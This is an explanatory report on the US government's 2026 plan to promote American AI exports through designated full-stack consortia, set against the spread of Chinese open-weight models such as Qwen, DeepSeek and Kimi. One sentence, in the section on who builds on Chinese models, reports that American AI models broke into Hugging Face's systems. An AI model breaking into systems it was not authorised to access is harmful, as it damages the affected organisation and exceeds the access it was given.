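# The US "national champions" plan for selling American AI abroad against Chinese open models

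## What was announced in November 2026

The "national champions" plan is the Trump administration's effort to help American artificial intelligence companies win customers abroad, especially against Chinese competitors. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, it is carried out through the American AI Exports Program, which the US Department of Commerce set up under an executive order of July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, Commerce picks among the offers, and American officials promote the chosen ones around the world. In autumn 2026 Commerce renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

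In March 2026, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced a call for proposals, William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, linked America's continued lead in AI to its ability to export AI to allies. When the call opened on 1 April, he spoke of a world whose next AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values".

Many of the best-known Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek's, are open-weight, while the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, are closed. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training the model on data. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of an approved cloud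 service, and customers pay to send it requests. Running an open-weight model still takes chips, electricity and expertise, but the model itself is free to download, and American officials have to persuade foreign buyers to pay for a different one.

### The Wall Street Journal's report

On Sunday 15 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies AI "national champions". Economic policy has long used the term for a company that a government favours as its country's representative in an industry. The Journal named five of the companies: Nvidia, which designs the chips that most advanced AI runs on; Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power through their cloud businesses; and the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

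*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports* (Stan, 2026) summarized the story in detail the next morning. According to Stan, the plan aims to get foreign governments and companies to choose American AI over Chinese technology by bundling American chips, models and other products into packages that are easier for overseas customers to buy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would unveil the list, perhaps within a week, though the timing could still change. Beijing has its own export push. Stan adds that Chinese state media reported in October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had received official clearance to take their models overseas.

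The Journal's reporters relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Reuters said in a short dispatch that it could not immediately verify the story. The Jerusalem Post ran the dispatch as *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, although the text refers to "more than two dozen" firms. The five names and the phrase "national champions" therefore come only from the Journal's sources. The Journal also read the plan as a sign that the administration was pressing on with its technology strategy despite the turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned three days before.

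### The 33 packages

On Monday 16 November the Department of Commerce designated its first 33 export packages. The announcement is hard to understand without a few of the programme's terms. *AI Consortia*, a department web page for companies thinking of applying, defines most of them plainly.

A package is an offer to foreign buyers. In this first round it had to be "full-stack", meaning that it had to cover all five of the layers into which Commerce divides an AI system:

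1. Hardware: data centres, with their chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling.
2. Data pipelines and labelling: the tools that collect, clean and prepare data for a model.
3. Models: the AI models themselves, whether large and general or small and specialised.
4. Security: whatever protects the models, the data and the machines underneath.
5. Applications: the finished software or device that does a job for somebody.

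Hardly any company makes everything on that list, so Commerce takes proposals from consortia. A consortium is the company or group of companies that offers a package. Its anchor member is the American company that leads it and submits the proposal. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and uses a mix of its own and other firms' models.

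The number 33 therefore counts packages rather than companies. Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

The Department of Commerce had received 78 applications when the application period closed on 30 June, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). If each application was for one package, the 33 successful packages represent a little over four in ten applications. The other 45 may still succeed, since Stan describes the 33 as a first group.

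Designation is Commerce's decision to put a package on the list that American officials promote to foreign buyers, which the department calls a "menu". A team at Commerce first checks that the proposal is complete, then reviews whether its substance serves the national interest. A foreign ministry that wants an AI system can choose from the listed packages, and American officials will help it reach a deal with the consortium behind the one it prefers.

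On its web page, the Department of Commerce promises designated consortia advocacy with foreign officials, priority access to federal financing and priority processing of export licences, which companies need to ship advanced AI chips and some other goods to certain destinations. Under the formal notice of April 2026, however, officials may give such help when they determine that it serves US interests, and designation guarantees neither financing nor any other benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). IANS pointed out that a chosen consortium gets access to government support but still has to find a customer.

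All 33 packages come from "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that keep a full-stack package on offer whether or not anyone has asked for it. The International Trade Administration, the arm of Commerce that runs the programme, uses the term in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. On the day of the designations, Commerce also announced a second route for "on-demand" consortia, with applications opening on 30 November. Companies form one of these for a single foreign deal they have already identified, and they need to supply only the layers that deal requires. For example, a hospital group abroad that already has a data centre might want a model, an application and security for both, but no hardware.

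### One list or two?

Did Commerce do on Monday what the Journal's sources had expected within the week? Probably, though the fit is loose.

Several similarities support the view that the plan the Journal described is the full-stack export programme. Both involve the Commerce Department and its secretary, Lutnick, who supplied the statement that went out with the designations. A bundle of chips, models and other products that is easier for foreigners to buy is a fair description of a full-stack package. The aims are also similar. According to EconoTimes' summary, the executive order of July 2025 told Commerce to promote American AI exports and to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from US adversaries, which is close to what the Journal described sixteen months later.

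The numbers match less well. The Journal reported more than two dozen companies, while Commerce listed 33 packages led by 19 companies. "More than two dozen companies" is not a natural description of either figure. Of the five companies the Journal named, Anthropic is the hardest to reconcile with the Commerce list, because it reportedly leads none of the packages and is a partner in two. Microsoft, by contrast, does lead. The Journal's sources may have been counting partners as well as leaders, which would include Anthropic and bring the total above 19. This is a guess, and the sources may equally have been describing an earlier draft of the list or a different list.

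Neither Stan nor IANS, in reporting the designations, attributes the words "national champion" to Commerce. The programme's own terms are consortia, anchor members and designated packages. Armada (2026), a chosen firm that sells computing infrastructure, called itself a "priority team leader" in a press release on the day of the announcement. It would hardly have left out "national champion" in its own publicity if the department had offered it that title. Most likely, the phrase came from the Journal or its sources and Commerce did not use it for the American firms.

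There may still be a separate list of champions. On 19 November, three days after the designations, Stan reported the 33 consortia but described the naming of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as champions as still to come. The practical effect of such a list would depend on what the government attaches to it. The benefits Commerce has put in writing so far go to designated packages, and even a company as prominent as Anthropic can find that its only claim on them is through a consortium someone else leads.

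### Two meanings of "national champion"

The term "national champion" has a different meaning in the programme's rules than in the Journal. Under the rules of April 2026, a "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company that Commerce allows to supply the main hardware or the model in a package for its own country. For example, a French developer's model could replace an American one in a package for France. The administration's National Champions Initiative of February 2026 also concerned the leading firms of partner countries.

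The press used "national champion" for American companies that Washington wants to see win abroad, while the rules use it for local companies in foreign markets that Washington is willing to include so that an American package can win. One sale could involve both kinds of firm. The double meaning causes serious confusion in secondhand accounts. The statement "the programme gives national champions a role" is true of the foreign firms under the written rules, but for the American firms it depends on a newspaper report.

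### From "AI" to "SI"

The change of name matters less, but it can confuse anyone who reads the documents in order. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that officials used to call AI, including data-cleaning software and data-centre cooling equipment. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human being, which may or may not exist one day.

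Commerce switched from "AI" to "SI", for "super intelligence", in stages. The page for the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a planned national gateway for exports of the technology, dates from March 2026. By its last revision, on 2 October, the page had its new title, but its banner still read "National AI Center". In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new limits on remote use of advanced chips, which it called "super intelligence (SI) chips". Companies in the programme have also adopted the term. Armada now calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". "Sovereign" here refers to a country's ability to run and control its own AI without another state being able to cut it off.

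Newspapers have mostly kept to "AI", and IANS explained to its readers that the American SI Exports Program "uses the term 'Super Intelligence'". The programme is the same under both names. Its legal basis is still Executive Order 14320, and the proposals that Commerce designated as SI packages in November were those that companies had submitted as AI packages by the end of June.

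## How far Chinese open-weight models have spread abroad

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Foreign developers can download it from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models, without contacting Alibaba, negotiating a contract or involving an embassy. DeepSeek's models are available the same way, as are Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and GLM, from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

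The American packages therefore compete with open-weight models that leave few sales records. Unlike a company that charges for access, a company that publishes its model for download has to estimate who uses it from the same incomplete public counts as everyone else. By these counts, Chinese models are well ahead of American open-weight models, and on one popular service they are also ahead of American closed models. The counts are much weaker evidence of use by governments and large companies, the buyers the Commerce Department hopes to reach.

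### From download to product

A model's licence determines what users may do with its files. *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert's October lecture at Harvard, sorts the main models by licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen the Apache 2.0 licence, and both let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Some newer licences add conditions. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above $10 billion. Still, more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures that the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 published in August in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

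Users can run a model unchanged, but many adapt it first. Fine-tuning means training the model further on one's own data, such as a bank's past letters to customers, to improve it at a particular job. Quantising means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine, which usually makes it slightly less accurate. Hobbyists and small groups do much of this work and share the results on Hugging Face. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 39% of downloads in 2025 to models from such independent developers, up from 17% before 2022. Many users of Chinese models are therefore running versions that an independent developer adapted.

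Users without suitable machines can pay American companies such as Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten to run open-weight models on their servers. The customer's data then goes to the host and need not go to China. OpenRouter, a routing service, gives a developer's software a single connection to many models, open and closed, and passes each request to the chosen model.

A company can fine-tune Qwen, rename it and sell it inside an accounting program. The Kimi K3 licence requires products with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the words "Kimi K3", but Lambert remarks that such branding conditions have mostly failed to take hold.

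### Downloads and adaptations

The most careful count of downloads is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Hugging Face's spring report put the Chinese share at 41% of a year's downloads. That is lower than the share in *The ATOM Report*, partly because it covers the whole site, including many models from people with no clear national base.

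Download counts, however, are weak evidence of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand count every request to the server that holds the model's files, and software makes many of those requests automatically. A company that runs nightly tests on its program may fetch the same small model each time. The counts can also understate use. A ministry could download Qwen once and copy it to a thousand machines behind its own firewall, and only the first download would be counted. Lambert and Brand argue that the trend holds despite these problems, because the other usage data they could find moved in the same direction.

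The size of the downloaded models matters more for the American plan. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads among models whose size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. People use small models for jobs such as sorting documents or tagging text, often on an ordinary computer. A developer who starts with a small Qwen may well move to a large one later. But few of the people who download small models were about to buy Claude or GPT, let alone a data centre, so the download lead mostly measures a market where the American flagships do not compete.

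Some published totals also differ widely. In *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, published by the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) cited Hugging Face as showing more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million in more than two years. Even at the rate they recorded in February 2026, 154 million a month, six months of downloads would total only about 920 million. Lambert and Brand exclude several kinds of heavily used model, including those that turn text into numbers for search engines, which may explain part of the difference.

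Adaptations are better evidence of interest because making one takes work. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen in March. Its autumn report put the number above 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on 1 December 2026. These counts rely on uploaders to label the parent model, so they miss unlabelled adaptations and those that companies keep private. They also count every adaptation equally, regardless of how many people use it.

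### Use, as far as anyone can see it

OpenRouter's traffic comes closer to actual use because it consists of requests sent to models. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, which began with Commerce's designation of the 33 packages, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of those tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Chinese models came out ahead for the thirtieth week in a row.

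On these figures, the six Chinese models had 53% of the traffic, while the three American models in the top nine had 9%, or 19 trillion tokens. The national gap is probably smaller, because the other 80 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models. The Chinese lead also depends heavily on one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which processed 65 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the three American models combined.

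Low prices inflate the Chinese share of tokens, since people use more of what costs less. Spending is arguably the better measure for a plan meant to win paying customers. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), published on the Chinese government news portal China.org.cn, reported OpenRouter's figures for spending by task. The largest category was writing software, with 16.2% of all spending. An American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, led that category with 22% of the spending. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, though Moonshot had published its weights less than three weeks before.

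OpenRouter also covers only a small part of AI use. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, people who use the DeepSeek app, and hospitals that run Qwen on their own hardware. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and looks at hosting companies instead. One of them, Fireworks, announced in early November that it handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day for models its customers had customised. That is at least 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's total, though the figure does not separate Chinese models from the rest. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds probably host large amounts as well, but Lambert has not seen either company break down its usage by type of model.

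Surveys can capture some of this hidden use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on a survey of roughly 1,400 developers by the research company SlashData. Of those who used AI models, 79% used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. A foreign company that runs Qwen may therefore also be paying Anthropic, which download counts would not show. The survey was not limited to Chinese models, and it covered developers rather than the people who sign contracts.

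Mozilla found that developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a working product than a closed one. When asked about the obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 23% the difficulty of deploying and hosting the model. Only 17% said that the models were not good enough. An American full-stack package could spare the buyer most of these obstacles.

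Analysts at the bank UBS reported in June 2026 that about 60% of firms had limited their AI spending in some way, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. One common method is to send only the difficult requests to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one, which is sometimes a Chinese open-weight model. Firms that do this still buy American AI, but less of it. In June 2026, open-weight models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, an American platform for running websites and apps.

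### Who builds on Chinese models

Chinese models are a common base for new models in South Korea, a close American ally with its own AI industry. Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on South Korean models, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article drawing on Korean press accounts. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2% and the American share 79.5%. Qwen accounts for 864 of the models, almost all of the Chinese share.

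In 2025 the South Korean government tried to steer developers toward Korean models by naming five domestic firms, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, as national champions that would build competitive ones. A year later, Korean developers were choosing Qwen about three times as often as all Korean models combined. Government backing evidently does not determine which models developers download, though the study counts a hobbyist's upload the same as a Samsung product.

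AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, used Qwen as the base for a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, released in November 2025. Such projects need a base model that they can retrain on local languages and then give away, which a closed model does not allow.

American companies do the same thing on a larger scale. Between January and July 2026, most of the open-weight models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 腾讯科技's account of the summer report. The chip designer AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size. AMD and Nvidia adapt models largely to show what their own chips can do. American chip companies can therefore benefit when a Chinese model is popular, and the United States can still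 sell the hardware layer of Commerce's five layers to a buyer who chooses a Chinese model.

After American AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff used a Chinese model to investigate, Stan (2026) reported that August in *Hugging Face CEO*.

AI Singapore is the only one of these users that is part of a government's own AI effort, and it builds models for others to use. A ministry running its tax office on GLM would be a more direct loss for the American programme, but the usage figures could not show such a case.

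### The distance to the best closed models

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leading closed models, which gives foreign users more reason to choose it than if the gap were years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

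The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other estimates are similar. Hugging Face's autumn report gave a range of two to five months, and Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

There is no clear sign that the gap is closing. By Raschka's method, the American model Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The method excludes models that companies have built but not released, so the laboratories may be further apart than their released models.

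The three-month average also hides large differences between kinds of work. In software engineering the two sides are almost level. On the DeepSWE test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. By contrast, they thought nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the sensation it caused at the start of 2025.

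Open-weight models trail far behind the best closed models in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open-weight models scored below 10%. Closed models also handle very long documents better. When asked to find several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. In professional office work, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. By the usual formula, graders would prefer Fable 5 in about 63 of 100 direct comparisons. A law firm might pay a good deal for that difference, but a company that wants to sort its incoming email probably would not.

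### What Beijing allows out

For most of this period, Chinese developers published their weights without a clear official procedure, but Beijing is now setting one up. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 23 AI technologies, including methods for training large models, systems of AI agents and high-performance computing clusters. It also covers AI models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

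Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had cleared the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. 财联社 described it more modestly, as a completed registration that covers open-weight release and licensing to foreign customers. MiniMax's registration applies to some of its recent and forthcoming models. People abroad had already been using DeepSeek for almost two years, so the announcement made nothing new available, but it did reassure companies that had feared the draft. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted the account as saying that AI firms could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual".

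Under the draft controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other software send requests to a model on its developer's servers. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover such access even when the model contains restricted technology. They would apply to transferring the technology or deploying it on servers overseas. Beijing would thus supervise open-weight releases but not the sale of access to closed models.

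A foreign company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever the ministries decide, because they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. But the company still depends on Beijing for upgrades. The best closed models improve every few months, so a company that could no longer get new Chinese weights would soon notice the difference. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage told 财联社 that the registrations would help with such worries, since many foreign customers had been holding back until the rules were clear.

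Chinese state media promote the models to foreign readers. The Global Times reported the Korean study and Qwen's 3 billion downloads in English, and China.org.cn reported the OpenRouter ranking in German. The data come from Hugging Face, OpenRouter and a Korean think tank, so there is no reason to dismiss them, but these outlets have an interest in choosing the largest numbers, though the German article also included the spending figures that favour Claude.

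Commercial pressure may do more than the ministries to limit what foreigners can download. Publishing weights wins users but brings in little money directly, because anyone may host the model and keep the fees. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, whose Qwen models have done more than any others to spread Chinese AI abroad, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Foreign customers can use it only as a closed model, so Alibaba, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has to persuade them to pay for its product and trust it as a supplier.

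## American efforts to export AI before the November announcement

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American policy on AI exports mainly limited who could buy chips. That month the departing Biden administration issued the broadest limits yet. Over the next 22 months the Trump administration dropped them, agreed to very large chip sales in the Gulf, and built the export programme that produced the 33 packages. Most parts of the November plan come from one of these steps.

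### Rationing chips by country

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries a quota of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls sensitive exports, published it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), bases the rule on American officials' judgement that advanced models could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

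The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how the quotas would have worked. Chip companies could sell without limit to 18 close allies. China and other countries of concern stayed under much stricter controls. Every other country could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs, the type of chip used to train and run most AI models. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement to align its efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

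The quota had exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the quota, which would have covered most purchases by universities and hospitals. Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could place up to 7% of their AI computing capacity around the world, probably hundreds of thousands of chips. A trusted company from a country that was not a close ally could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

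The Biden administration also wanted foreigners to buy American AI. It said in its fact sheet that it hoped the world's AI would run "on American rails". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. The Trump administration has kept all three aims but puts far more weight on promotion.

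The rule also restricted transferring the weights of the most advanced closed models to recipients that the US government did not trust, but it did not restrict publishing open weights. An American developer might therefore have needed permission to install its flagship model in a foreign data centre, while anyone in the same country could download DeepSeek-R1.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told its officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised a regulation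 to formalize the repeal and, later, a replacement rule.

This removed the quotas but left older licence requirements in place. According to a June 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, a requirement from November 2023 remained "fully in force". It covers advanced chips bound for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, even if the chips are shipped elsewhere.

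Dropping the rule therefore permitted larger sales to friendly countries without guaranteeing any. Under the quotas, a government knew roughly how many chips its companies could buy and what it had to sign to get more, whereas after the repeal it had to ask Washington. On the day of the repeal, the bureau also warned industry about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. A country that wanted to build a large data centre now had more reason to avoid Chinese chips and could hope for a better American offer than the old quota allowed.

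### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates got such an offer almost at once. On 15 May 2025, the day the Diffusion Rule's requirements would have taken effect, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity on ten square miles. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run the data centres and offer cloud services across the region. The computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the UAE agreed to check who was using it and to prevent chips from being diverted.

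Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. Each year's imports would be ten times a country's basic quota under the old Diffusion Rule. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest.

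The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because trusted American cloud companies could also have placed many chips in the UAE under the Diffusion Rule. G42's share is a fairer measure. *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Fortune, put that share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's previous flagship chip, over the life of the deal. Under that rule, G42 could have bought at most about a third as many, even with trusted status, though over a shorter period. The story also reported fears that some of the hardware would end up in China.

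The chips took a year to arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allowance was about a third of its annual share under the draft agreement. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the first delivery was confirmed in May 2026.

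In July 2026 Commerce went further and allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. Eighteen months earlier, the UAE had faced a quota. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, but AI policy was only part of the reason for the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security also cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for an American military operation in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). G42 has also volunteered to build a system that lets American officials see, in real time, who is using its chips. Few other governments could offer as much money and military cooperation, and some would not accept that kind of supervision.

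Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the approvals as part of a broader approach he calls "Compute Diplomacy". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls Biden's framework largely defensive and Trump's measures more aggressive and transactional. This is partly right, but Biden's officials had also planned to trade chips for policy commitments, by doubling the quotas of governments that signed agreements. The Trump administration made much bigger trades and negotiated them one at a time.

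The Gulf deals permitted sales that the old quotas would have limited, and they resembled the later export programme in some details. A local company took part alongside American ones, American firms operated the equipment, and Commerce's announcement called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion". But presidents and ministers had to negotiate the deals, which would be impractical for a health ministry that wants one data centre and some software.

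### The order of July 2025

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a summary on its website, explains why exports matter: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". On this view, selling an American system to a foreign hospital brings more than revenue, because the hospital's suppliers, programmers and regulators then get used to American technology.

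The plan's section on exports told the Commerce Department to gather proposals for full-stack packages from groups of companies. Other agencies would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements, according to the passage quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July, turned that section into instructions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), makes it American policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by supporting the spread of American ones. It does not name China or distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

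The order's main innovation was to bundle AI products for export. Nvidia could already sell chips abroad, subject to licences, and OpenAI could already sell access to its models. Under the order, the Commerce Department would call for proposals that combined all five layers later included in the November packages. Applicants had to name the countries or regions they were targeting, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they wanted. The secretary of commerce would choose among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.

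Bundling makes some sense against a competitor that gives its models away. Buyers who choose each layer separately can run a free Chinese model on American chips, as many do, while a complete package includes an American model unless a local one replaces it. But bundling makes the offer larger and more expensive, and a customer who wants only a model has little use for the rest.

The order directed federal agencies to support the chosen packages with existing tools, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. A committee under the secretary of state would coordinate this support. The order provided no new money, made its execution "subject to the availability of appropriations", and required every proposal to comply with existing export controls.

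The order also made the secretary of state responsible for developing a government-wide strategy to promote American AI. This included analysing foreign regulations that might disadvantage American products and helping partner countries adopt what the order calls "pro-innovation" rules. So the administration intended from the start to influence other countries' laws as well as sell them American AI.

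### What the India summit added

An all-American bundle is hard to sell to a government that wants its own AI industry. The administration tried to answer this objection at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who led the American delegation, argued that buying American AI would make a country more sovereign.

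*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) argues that AI systems are so complex that no country can make every part itself. A country that waits until it can will fall behind, so it should adopt the best components available now "while your national champions work to develop their own". Kratsios told the delegates that the best components are American, and that a country can keep control of them because American companies will build data centres that the customer owns, encryption can keep sensitive data within its borders, and local developers can retrain American open-source models on their own languages.

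Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that many panellists recognised how hard it is to develop large models from scratch and preferred to concentrate on particular national needs, such as public services that work across India's 22 languages. That difficulty is a reason to import parts of the stack, but it gives countries little reason to choose one foreign supplier over another. Kratsios claimed that American services were more capable and more cost-effective than their competitors "for nearly every application". His claim about cost is hard to reconcile with the low prices that have drawn so many developers to Chinese models.

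Ownership also gives a buyer only limited protection. A ministry that owns its data centre can keep using the chips inside it, but it may need American permission to buy the next generation, and a closed model may still run on its developer's servers. The argument works best for an American open-weight model running on the customer's own machines, which is also where Chinese developers compete most strongly.

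Kratsios's tone also differed from the order's. He said that the United States wanted to work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards", and he rejected global governance of AI altogether. Seven months earlier, Executive Order 14320 had aimed to ensure that American "standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The two positions are compatible if other countries adopt American standards voluntarily, though foreign officials who have read both might wonder how much choice they would have.

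The summit measures were more concrete. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists four, and the most important for the later packages was the National Champions Initiative. Under it, Commerce would integrate leading AI companies from partner countries into American packages. This was a concession, because the executive order had mentioned only American packages. Commerce later wrote the conditions into the programme's April rules.

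The second measure was financing. Kratsios said that developing countries, unlike richer ones, were held back by a lack of money and technical skill. The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help them adopt AI, and several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, would open their own AI programmes. The White House did not say in its announcement how large the World Bank fund would be. One of the few sums given that week was $200 million for Edge AI, a separate State Department programme to fund AI smartphones across the Indo-Pacific, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

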